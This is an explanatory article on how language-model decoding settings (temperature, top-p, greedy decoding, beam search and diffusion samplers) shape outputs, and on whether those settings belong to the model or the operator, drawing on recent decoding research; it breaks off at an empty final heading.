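# Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding: part of the AI or the operator's choice?

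## How a language model's scores become a sentence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure then picks one. Temperature sets how strongly that procedure favours likely pieces over unlikely ones, top-p rules out the least likely pieces, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely piece. Companies that build products on language models treat these as ordinary engineering settings, and for most purposes they are. But they also raise the question of what "the AI" refers to, because changing only a setting can make the same model give different, sometimes opposite, answers.

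### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, a numbered list of usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The prompt contains a person's question plus any accompanying instructions and earlier conversation. A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary.

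The network then turns the whole row of tokens into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. "Network" here means the trained weights, billions of numbers set by training, together with the computation they define. To get a token's logit, the network compares a vector that summarises the text so far with a vector that belongs to that token. The better the two line up, the higher the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. Only the differences between them matter, because adding the same constant to all of them does not change the probabilities, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

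The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy example in *The Token Not Taken*. A customer-support assistant has received the words "refund order please", and its vocabulary has just four tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. If the logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Their total is about 19.13, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These probabilities, before any setting alters them, are the next-token distribution.

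The network computes the same logits every time it runs with the same weights, tokens and numerical conditions. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to call language models inherently random, since the same network can often run with either a random or a non-random procedure for picking the next token.

### Picking a token, and then the next

The procedure that picks a token is called the sampler. In its simplest form, it draws a token at random according to the next-token distribution. It lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that "look up" occupies the stretch up to 0.637, "escalate" the stretch from there to 0.839, and so on. A random number generator then supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.70 gives "escalate". The generator is usually pseudo-random, meaning that its numbers look random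 but repeat exactly if it starts again from the same seed. All the information about language is in the lengths of the stretches, and the generator's number adds none.

The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit. A single pick can therefore change the rest of the answer. Once "escalate" is in the text, for example, the network scores every later token as the continuation of a text in which the assistant has escalated the case.

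### Temperature

Temperature is a number, T, that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, dividing by T leaves the logits unchanged.

If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the logits become 4 and 0, and the first token's probability rises to 0.98. At T = 2 they become 1 and 0, and its probability falls to 0.73. The pattern may be easier to see in odds, which are about 7.4 to 1 at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares them, to about 55 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, about 2.7 to 1.

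The ranking never changes. Whichever token leads at one temperature leads at all of them, and only the margin moves. The support assistant's four actions come out like this:

| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

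Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a refusal from roughly one run in fifty to one in thirteen, without changing the network.

The formula is undefined at a temperature of exactly 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Software that accepts the value usually switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This convention is reasonable because the formula's probabilities concentrate on that token as T approaches zero. Greedy decoding involves no chance, but it still counts as a sampler in the sense used here. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats it as the limiting case of a distribution that puts all its probability on one token.

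### Top-k and top-p

At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of being selected. Even small chances add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is then about one in four million, and once one is selected, the network has to continue from it. Top-k and top-p address this by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw.

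Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains so that it sums to one again. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking adding up probabilities and stops as soon as the total reaches p. Applied to the support assistant at T = 1, the rules keep the following:

| Rule | Tokens kept | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | look up | 1 |
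| Top-k with k = 2 | look up, escalate | 0.76, 0.24 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | look up, escalate, ask | 0.65, 0.21, 0.14 |

Top-p is used as well as top-k because a fixed k suits some positions in a text and not others. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, and a k of 50 lets 49 poor candidates through. At the start of a story, hundreds of tokens might be suitable, and the same k excludes good ones. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, top-p was meant to solve this problem by varying the number of tokens it keeps with the shape of the distribution.

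The effect of a given temperature and top-p also depends on the order in which the software applies them. If temperature is applied first, which Aboulalaâ describes as the usual convention, a top-p of 0.95 keeps two of the assistant's four actions at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four, including refusal, at T = 2. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* seems to describe the opposite order. In its example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes C before temperature is used to choose between A and B. In that order, a top-p of 0.95 would exclude the refusal at any temperature.

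### Beam search

Each of the procedures above picks one token at a time and keeps it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, but the resulting text may not be the most probable text overall, because a slightly less probable early token can lead to a much more probable continuation. The most probable complete text is called the mode. Nobody can find it by checking every candidate, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 texts of just 20 tokens.

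Beam search is a compromise between greedy decoding and checking every possible text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with possible next tokens, keeps only the highest-scoring results, and repeats until the texts are complete. A text's score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, which ranks texts in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. Each extra token can only lower that sum, so short texts have an unfair advantage. A common correction divides the score by the text's length raised to a power, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.6 and 1.

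In an invented example of how far this can depart from greedy decoding, someone asks the support assistant whether an order qualifies for a refund. The first token is "No" with probability 0.6 or "Yes" with probability 0.4. After "No", a full stop that ends the answer has a probability of 0.55, and a comma that leads into an explanation has 0.45. After "Yes", the full stop has 0.9 and the comma 0.1.

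Greedy decoding picks "No" (probability 0.6) and then the full stop (0.55), so that complete answer has a probability of 0.33. Beam search with two partial texts keeps both "No" and "Yes" after the first step. "Yes" with a full stop has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so beam search returns "Yes". This is also the mode, the most probable complete answer, because no answer that begins with "No" and a comma can exceed 0.27. However, answers that begin with "No" have a combined probability of 0.6, so plain sampling at temperature 1 would start with "No" about 60% of the time.

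Beam search is used mainly for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. According to Aboulalaâ, it had disappeared by 2026 from conversational systems, which now normally sample with temperature and top-p.

### Who sets the values

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is whoever deploys it in a product, for instance a shop that runs a support assistant. The user is the person who types the question.

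Most operators reach a model through the developer's programming interface (API) and send their settings with the prompt. The developer decides which settings the API accepts, their ranges and their defaults. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and recommends changing either temperature or top-p but not both. Anthropic lists a range from 0 to 1 for models that take the setting, with 1 as the default, so an operator can sharpen the next-token distribution but can't flatten it. Its documentation adds that results won't be fully deterministic even at 0. Hydari and Iqbal mention some likely reasons: low-level numerical routines and the other requests processed in the same batch can shift the probabilities slightly before the sampler acts. Operators also have fewer settings to choose than they used to, because some newer models can return an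 error when a request specifies temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) include Claude Haiku 5.5 among these models.

Users of a chat product generally can't change these settings, and often can't find out their values. Aboulalaâ reports that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose theirs, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, gives a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, the temperature its web interface uses.

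Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the network also runs the sampler, so the division of labour mostly disappears. They can choose temperatures that no commercial interface would accept, or write their own selection rule.

### Which answer did the AI give?

Suppose two shops deploy the refund assistant with the same weights and prompt, so the network computes the same probabilities for the first token. One shop chooses greedy decoding and its customer reads "No", while the other chooses beam search and its customer reads "Yes". Neither shop's sampler used a random number, so the difference isn't due to chance. It is unclear which answer to attribute to the AI.

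Aboulalaâ insists that the model outputs the entire distribution, and that selecting a word from it is a separate decision problem. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but it leaves open whether "the AI" means the part that computes the distribution or something larger that includes the selection. There are three main answers. On the network-only view, the AI is the network, and the sampler is an external device that reads its output. On the network-plus-sampler view, the AI is the network together with the settings it runs under. On the whole-deployment view, the AI is the running product, including its prompt, tools, filters and sampler.

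## Whether the network and the sampler can be separated

Engineers often say that the sampler is not part of the model, and Aboulalaâ's distinction between the distribution and the choice of a word is a careful version of that claim. It fits most software, which stores the weights in a file and receives the temperature with each request. For some settings, though, the division is a matter of convenience, because anyone who holds the weights can write the setting into them and get exactly the same behaviour.

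### Writing the temperature into the weights

The network's last layer turns h, the vector that summarises the text so far, into logits. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token, and then adds a vector b, which has one number for each token (many models leave b out):

z = Wh + b

The sampler divides z by the temperature before the softmax, and the division carries through:

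z / T = (W / T)h + b / T

The right-hand side has the same form as the original layer. An operator who requests a temperature of 2 therefore gets the same probabilities, apart from rounding, as somebody who halves every number in W and b and samples at temperature 1. For the refund assistant, halving turns the logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into 1.25, 0.675, 0.5 and −0.5. Plain sampling from the edited network then denies a refund 7.9% of the time, as the original network does at temperature 2. In some models W also turns incoming tokens into vectors, so anyone halving it has to make a separate copy first.

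A fixed logit bias, which operators use to discourage or ban a token, is even simpler to fold into the network. Subtracting 5 from the logit for "deny" at every step is the same as subtracting 5 from that token's entry in b. Either way, the assistant's chance of denying a refund at temperature 1 falls from about one in fifty to about one in 7,600.

This makes "temperature 1" a less natural baseline than it sounds. If the developer had released the halved weights, operators would have to request a temperature of 0.5 to get what they now get at 1. A good reason to still treat 1 as the baseline is that training normally measures a model's errors at temperature 1, so training settled how large the numbers in W should be. But that reason depends on how the weights were produced, and the formula alone doesn't single out one scale as the network's own.

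### What does not fold in

Top-p can't be reproduced this way, by changing the numbers already in the last layer, because it depends on the whole distribution at each step. For example, "ask for clarification" has a logit of 1.0 and a probability of 0.142, and a top-p of 0.95 keeps it. If "look up" has a logit of 5 instead of 2.5 at another point in the conversation, and the other three logits are the same as before, "look up" alone holds 95.5% of the probability. The same top-p then discards "ask for clarification", even though its logit is still 1.0. No fixed change to b can keep a token in one case and remove it in the other. Top-p also gives the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero, which the softmax never does. A programmer could still add top-p to the network as one more operation after the logits.

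Greedy decoding is only the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the refund assistant departs from its leading action about once in 96,000 draws, which for most purposes is greedy decoding. But if two tokens have logits only 0.01 apart, the higher one is chosen over the other 52% of the time at 0.1, and 73% of the time at 0.01. Because logits can be arbitrarily close, no single temperature above zero approximates greedy decoding in every context, and W can't be divided by zero. Beam search is even further from temperature sampling, because it compares whole stretches of text.

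The draw can't be folded into the network either. However much of the sampler an engineer moves into W and b, the network still computes probabilities, and some procedure has to use them to pick a token.

### Two papers that treat temperature as a change of model

Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, write that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. They make this remark in passing and don't argue for it. Their framework represents all possible texts as a tree with a probability on every branch, and a new temperature changes those probabilities throughout. They later list decoding parameters, alongside architecture, size and training data, among the things that determine the model's probabilities. Counting a model at a new temperature as a different model is a reasonable convention for measuring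 uncertainty, but it doesn't establish anything about which system is speaking.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, do give a formula. Their paper is about perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, and part of it studies a model that copies strings of 0s and 1s. If the model gives one of the two symbols a probability of 1 − γ, then sampling at temperature θ gives that symbol a probability of

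(1 − γ)^(1/θ) / [(1 − γ)^(1/θ) + γ^(1/θ)]

Changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the model's confidence. A model that is 90% confident behaves at temperature 2 like a model that is 75% confident at temperature 1. Veličković and colleagues restrict this result to temperatures above zero and use it to drop temperature from the rest of their analysis.

The result holds for two symbols, where one number describes the whole distribution, but it doesn't carry over in that form to a full vocabulary. The refund assistant gives its leading action a probability of 0.637, which falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. With only two possible actions, the same 0.637 would fall to 0.570. Folding T into W works for any number of tokens, but it produces a different last layer, which "a different level of confidence" doesn't fully describe.

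### Training a network to set its own temperature

In the folding argument the temperature is a constant that somebody chose. Researchers have also trained networks to compute it.

Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, attached a small extra network to Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and left Llama's weights unchanged. The extra network takes h as input and assigns a probability to each of several preset temperatures (six values from 0 to 1 in most of the experiments). The system then samples the next token at the most probable temperature. One version chooses the temperature once per reply, and another chooses it for every token.

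To train the extra network, they generated several replies to each prompt at various temperatures and scored them with a separate scoring model or by checking the answer. They then made the temperatures used for the best reply more likely and those used for the worst less likely. The network learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. When every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", the average temperature was 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest. The gains were modest. On a varied set of user requests, the per-reply version won between 51% and 55% of comparisons against each fixed temperature.

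Dhuliawala and colleagues also proposed more than one training objective, and two of them differ on whether the temperature module is part of the model. One treats word generation as an external mechanism that receives a temperature. The other treats the module as internal and averages over temperatures, so that the whole system has a single next-token distribution. Training with either objective gave a score of 81.59% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as greedy decoding.

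Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, extended the idea to top-p with a system called AutoDeco. They complain that "end-to-end" is the wrong name for language models whose last step depends on hand-tuned settings. AutoDeco adds two small networks, called heads, beside the last layer. For each token it works like this:

1. The base network computes h.
2. The last layer computes the logits from h, while the first head predicts a temperature from h.
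3. The second head predicts a top-p value from h and the predicted temperature.
4. The program rescales and filters the logits with those two values, and draws a token from what remains.

Nobody knows the right temperature for a given token, so there were no correct answers to train the heads on. Wang and colleagues instead trained them to make the final distribution, after temperature and top-p were applied, give a high probability to the token that actually came next in a sample solution. Training depends on measuring how a small change in a setting would change the error, which ordinary top-p doesn't allow because it either keeps a token or deletes it. So during training they replaced the cutoff with a gradual reduction in weight. Tokens inside the limit keep their full weight, a token whose running total exceeds the limit by 0.05 keeps about 22%, and one that exceeds it by 0.2 keeps about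 0.2%.

They froze the base models and trained only the heads, for 400 steps on about 6,000 solutions that the base models had generated to problems from a mathematics dataset. Greedy decoding already gives the right answer for many tokens, which pushes the predicted temperature towards zero, so they left out a large share of those tokens (60%, for example).

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. "Default" means a temperature of 1 with no top-p.

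| Base model | Greedy | Default | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

Wang and colleagues also tested general knowledge, science questions, programming and instruction following. Three of the models gained between 0.8 and 3.4 points over the default. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they report a gain of 4.4 points, but the four scores they list show an average gain of about 1.6. The default is also a fairly weak baseline, since many operators tune their settings. In a harder comparison, AutoDeco came within one point of the best fixed temperature and top-p for each test, which Wang and colleagues found by searching on the test questions themselves. The heads added 1 to 2% to the running time.

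Users could also influence the settings through the prompt. After further training, a request for low diversity lowered the average predicted temperature from 0.72 to 0.61. The control was loose, because even a request for no randomness lowered the temperature only modestly. Wang and colleagues left this feature out of the models they released.

AutoDeco makes it harder to say that temperature is always the operator's control, because its trained weights compute the temperature from the text. But the heads can still be separated from the rest, since the base model is frozen and whoever runs it can detach them and go back to a fixed temperature. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) describes a very similar arrangement as a separate agent that observes a frozen model and adjusts its temperature and top-p. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026)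 goes further and trains the choice of temperature jointly with the generation of tokens, on the same reward. The weights that produce the logits are then trained alongside the choice of temperature, so anyone who later imposes a fixed temperature runs them under conditions they weren't trained for.

### Text diffusion models

The models discussed so far all write from left to right, so someone who holds the network-only view can cite a natural distribution over texts. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text at temperature 1. The weights fix that probability before any operator chooses a setting.

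Text diffusion models fill in many positions of a text over a series of steps. In the masked kind, every position starts blank. The network outputs a distribution over tokens for each blank, based on the tokens already in place. A sampler then selects which blanks to fill and how many at a time, draws tokens for them, and runs the network again.

Suppose a refund assistant of this kind has to complete "___, we ___ refund this order", where the first blank can be "Yes" or "No" and the second "can" or "can't". When both are blank, the network gives each option a probability of 0.5. Once either is filled, the network always gives the matching word for the other, so a sampler that fills one blank at a time always produces a consistent reply. A sampler that fills both in one step draws the two words independently, as *ParallelBench* (2025) explains, so half the customers read "Yes, we can't" or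 "No, we can".

The order in which the blanks are filled can also affect how likely a text is. Suppose that with both blanks empty, the network gives "can" a probability of 0.6 but still gives "Yes" 0.5. Filling the first blank first then yields "Yes, we can" half the time, while filling the second blank first yields it 60% of the time. Taguchi (2026) states in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that all orders agree if the network's probabilities come from one joint distribution over whole texts. A masked model's probabilities are not guaranteed to do so.

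Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, separate the effect of the order in which positions are filled from the effect of filling several at once. Order makes no difference if the network is perfect and the sampler fills one position at a time. Filling several positions at once is harmless only if they are independent given the rest, which words in a sentence rarely are. In an artificial test with no network error, filling blocks of eight positions at once broke a built-in rule almost half the time. They also had LLaDA, an open-weight diffusion model with eight billion parameters, add ten-digit numbers. Across four configurations, its accuracy was 69 to 84% when the sampler filled the answer from left to right, and 89 to 99% when it filled the positions with the most confident predictions first. Accuracy was 87 to 94% when the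 sampler worked from right to left, the direction in which carries move.

Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, put the general point in a formula. The probability of a text x has two labels, one for the trained weights θ and one for the rule π that picks which blanks to fill:

p_θ^π(x)

A single trained network therefore defines a family of distributions over texts, one for each rule. When the rule involves no randomness, the probability of a text can be computed exactly. Researchers used this method to score multiple-choice answers with LLaDA, with the program returning the most probable answer. On reading-comprehension questions from the American law school admission test, accuracy was 60.2% under a rule that first fills the positions where the network is most confident, and 65.1% under one that fills positions from left to right. Both tests used the same weights and questions,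 and the scoring involved no random draw.

Choosing the sampling rule that matches training would single out one distribution for a masked model, as temperature 1 does for ordinary models. That rule is to fill the blanks in a uniformly random order. Turok and colleagues note that no large masked model generates text this way, because the quality is worse, so users would never see text sampled from the distribution with the best claim to be the network's own.

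Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that starts from 256 random tokens rather than blanks and revises them together, typically in about 12 passes. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, and one part of the training, called sampler distillation, cut the number of passes needed. The finished weights can still generate one token at a time, with slightly worse results, so whoever runs the model can choose between two ways of producing text. Developers can also train the order in which a model generates tokens. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) proposes learning the order and the diffusion model together, much as AutoDeco learns a temperature.

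A defender of the network-only view can still point to the diffusion network itself, a fixed function from a partly finished text to probabilities for each position, which exists with or without a sampler. But the defender can no longer say that the network alone determines how likely each reply is.

### Control and origin

Suppose one operator sends a temperature of 2 with every request, while another runs the same network with the last layer's weights halved and the temperature left at 1. No test of the replies could tell the two assistants apart, so anyone who counts the last layer as part of the AI but not the temperature needs a reason that doesn't come from the replies. However, matching replies don't prove that two systems are the same in every respect that matters. An impossibly large table of prompts and reply probabilities would also match the network's replies, and few people would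 call the table the same system.

One such reason is that the first shop can switch to 0.5 tomorrow or use a different value for each customer, while the second has to edit the weights, which a commercial API normally doesn't allow. Another is that training produced W by reducing errors over an enormous amount of text, while an employee chose the number 2 out of personal preference. Also, if both shops trained their weights further in the same way, they would generally end up with assistants that behave differently, because they would start from different numbers.

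These reasons support the common claim in the usual case, where an operator types in a temperature, but not in every case. With AutoDeco, training produced the rule that sets the temperature and the operator sends no value, so by both origin and control the temperature belongs to the network. If a shop bans a word by editing b, the ban is still the shop's rule, even though it is now stored among the weights. With DiffusionGemma the two reasons conflict, because training shaped the weights to work in few passes, but anyone who downloads them can change the number of passes.

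## Whether greedy or beam output is the model's considered answer

Many people take the text a model produces at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) as what it "really thinks", and text at higher temperatures as the same opinion with noise added. The usual reasons are that greedy decoding uses no randomness, always picks the network's top choice and should give the same answer every time. Researchers rely on a similar idea when they score a model on a single greedy run, which *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of two common ways to evaluate models. Beam search might seem even better at finding the model's considered answer, since it looks for a probable text and not just a probable next token.

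Greedy decoding uses no randomness, but that doesn't prove much about whether its output is the model's considered answer. A sampler that always took the least probable token would use no randomness either, and its output would be gibberish. Sampling at temperature 1 with a fixed seed also repeats exactly, but nobody thinks the answer from any particular seed is the considered one. The case for temperature 0 therefore depends mostly on whether the most probable token is special.

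### Top token, top text and top meaning

Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant a question, and its answer starts with token A or token B. After A, five continuations are equally likely. After B, one continuation is much likelier than the other. Multiplying the probabilities along each text gives this:

| First token | Continuations | Probability of each text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | five at 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
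| B (0.4) | one at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.36 and 0.04 | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding picks A and then one of its five equally likely continuations, so it returns a text with a probability of 0.12. The most likely single text starts with B and has a probability of 0.36, and beam search finds it by keeping two partial texts. However, the five texts that start with A have a combined probability of 0.60, so the output is more likely to start with A than to be that B text.

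Which answer is most probable depends on what the texts mean. Suppose the customer asked for a refund, A is "No", B is "Yes", and the five continuations after A are different wordings of the same refusal. The most probable meaning is then a refusal, with probability 0.60. Greedy decoding returns a refusal, but the mode is a text that begins with "Yes". Now suppose the customer asked when a parcel will arrive. A is "On", followed by one of five weekdays, and B is "It", followed by "has arrived" (0.9) or "is lost" (0.1). Each weekday has a probability of only 0.12, so the most probable meaning is that the parcel has arrived, with probability 0.36. That is also the mode, but greedy decoding returns a weekday. The probabilities of the texts are the same in both cases, and neither procedure takes their meaning into account.

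As in the earlier beam search example, greedy decoding misses the most probable sequence because it doesn't look ahead. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) describes samplers as solutions to decision problems. In its framework, greedy decoding is the best policy for someone who gives no weight to rewards later in the text.

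If the whole answer is one token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, the greedy output is also the mode, and usually the most probable meaning. Temperature 0 then shows which option the network gives the highest probability, but not the margin, so an option that leads by 51 to 49 looks the same as one that leads by 99 to 1.

### What the most probable texts look like

Researchers found in 2019 and 2020 that searching more thoroughly for a model's most probable text produced worse text. If the most probable text were the model's considered answer, the search should have produced better text.

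Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that was guaranteed to find the mode of an English-to-German translation system. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so the program could safely drop any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 sentences. BLEU, in the table, measures overlap with a human translation.

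| Search | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. To see how this can happen, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text immediately, and 0.7 to each of the 20 tokens of a good translation. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty one's. Banning very short translations didn't solve the problem, because exact search then returned many that were only slightly longer than the new minimum. A larger model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for about a quarter of the sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists a similar system's ten most probable translations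 of one sentence, with the empty text first and the best translation tenth.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the fault lay at least partly in searching for the mode, not only in the network. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence from several translation systems. Empty translations were rare. Among sentences that produced any, they appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples on average. Beam search's output was often rare too. For Nepali and Sinhala, where the systems had little training data, it appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one test sentence in ten. The samples also matched human translations in length better than beam output did. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

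Eikema and Aziz proposed using the whole distribution to choose a translation. Their method, a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws 30 samples and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the others. With a similarity measure based on meaning, it would tend to return the refusal in the refund example and "It has arrived" in the parcel example. Neither greedy decoding nor the mode returns both. Eikema and Aziz had to use a cruder measure, based on matching words. On their test sets the method scored 28.8 on average, about the same as beam search (28.6) and well above a single random sample (22.4), so their results don't support treating one random draw as the best answer either.

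"Arbitrary" may be too strong, since any particular long text has a low probability, even a good one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, also treats the mode as a poor choice, but for different reasons. It examines what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable texts can still be useful.

Beam search usually avoids the empty text because it fails to find it. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) measured the surprisal of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and found that beam search favours texts in which surprisal is spread fairly evenly. Ending a translation immediately concentrates all of the surprisal in one step, so a narrow beam tends to drop that option. According to a theory in linguistics, human speakers also spread information evenly, which may explain why people like the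 results. But the preference for even surprisal comes from the search procedure, not the network's ranking of whole texts, so part of what makes the text good depends on the operator's decision to use beam search.

Longer and freer texts have a different problem, which is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of the continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 28.9% for beam search and 0.3% for human text. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that it will come again. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to repetition in the training data.

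Holtzman and colleagues also doubted that better search or larger models would help, because people leave out what is obvious and so don't write the most predictable text. With GPT-2, plain sampling rarely looped but often became incoherent, so they proposed top-p. The models they tested were small by present standards and lacked the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The exact rates therefore don't carry over to current products, but the gap between probable text and good text doesn't depend on a model's size.

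### Sharpening whole texts instead of tokens

There are two ways to sharpen a distribution, and they can move an answer in opposite directions. This complicates the argument that a low temperature is a less extreme way than greedy decoding or the mode to find which answers the network gives high probability.

Halving the temperature squares each token's probability and rescales. For the first token in the example, this gives

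P(A) = 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

The other way is to square the probability of each complete text and then rescale:

P(B) = (0.36² + 0.04²) / (0.36² + 0.04² + 5 × 0.12²) = 0.65

Lowering the temperature raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.69, while squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole texts raises B's from 0.40 to 0.65. In the limit, the first method becomes greedy decoding and the second returns the mode.

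Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that low-temperature sampling differs in general from sampling from what they call the power distribution. For a power α, low-temperature sampling weights each token by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that start with it and then raising the sum to α. The power distribution raises each text's probability to α before adding, so it favours tokens that lead to a few very probable texts over tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

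Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it like this, with α = 4:

1. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. It compares the old and new versions by their whole-text probabilities raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how likely the program was to write each version. A better score makes the new version more likely to replace the old one.
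4. After ten rounds of rewriting it moves on to the next block.

They compared this with reinforcement learning, which retrains the network on problems with checkable answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | Phi-3.5-mini, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
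| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all four columns without changing the model's weights. Still, most of Qwen's gain in mathematics came from low temperature alone (19 of 25 points), and power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. Karan and Du got their best results with an intermediate power, so even on their approach the most likely output isn't the ideal. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the ordinary one mainly at a few points where the network is uncertain about the next token. The choice between A and B is a simplified example of such a point.

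Power sampling's advantage over greedy decoding shrinks or vanishes on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, power sampling beat greedy decoding by about 2 to 4 points. On two years of the AIME, a difficult school competition, greedy decoding did better in three of four comparisons and was 0.4 points behind in the fourth. It also matched or beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 every time. But each year has only 30 problems, and the researchers ran greedy decoding once, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Power sampling also roughly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%.

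Models with more post-training tend to show the reverse. In the AutoDeco tests, three of the four models did worse on competition mathematics with greedy decoding than with sampling at temperature 1. This would be odd if the top token at each step were the product of the network's best thinking. Accuracy doesn't settle which answer is the considered one, though, because a considered answer can be wrong.

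### Why temperature 0 still varies

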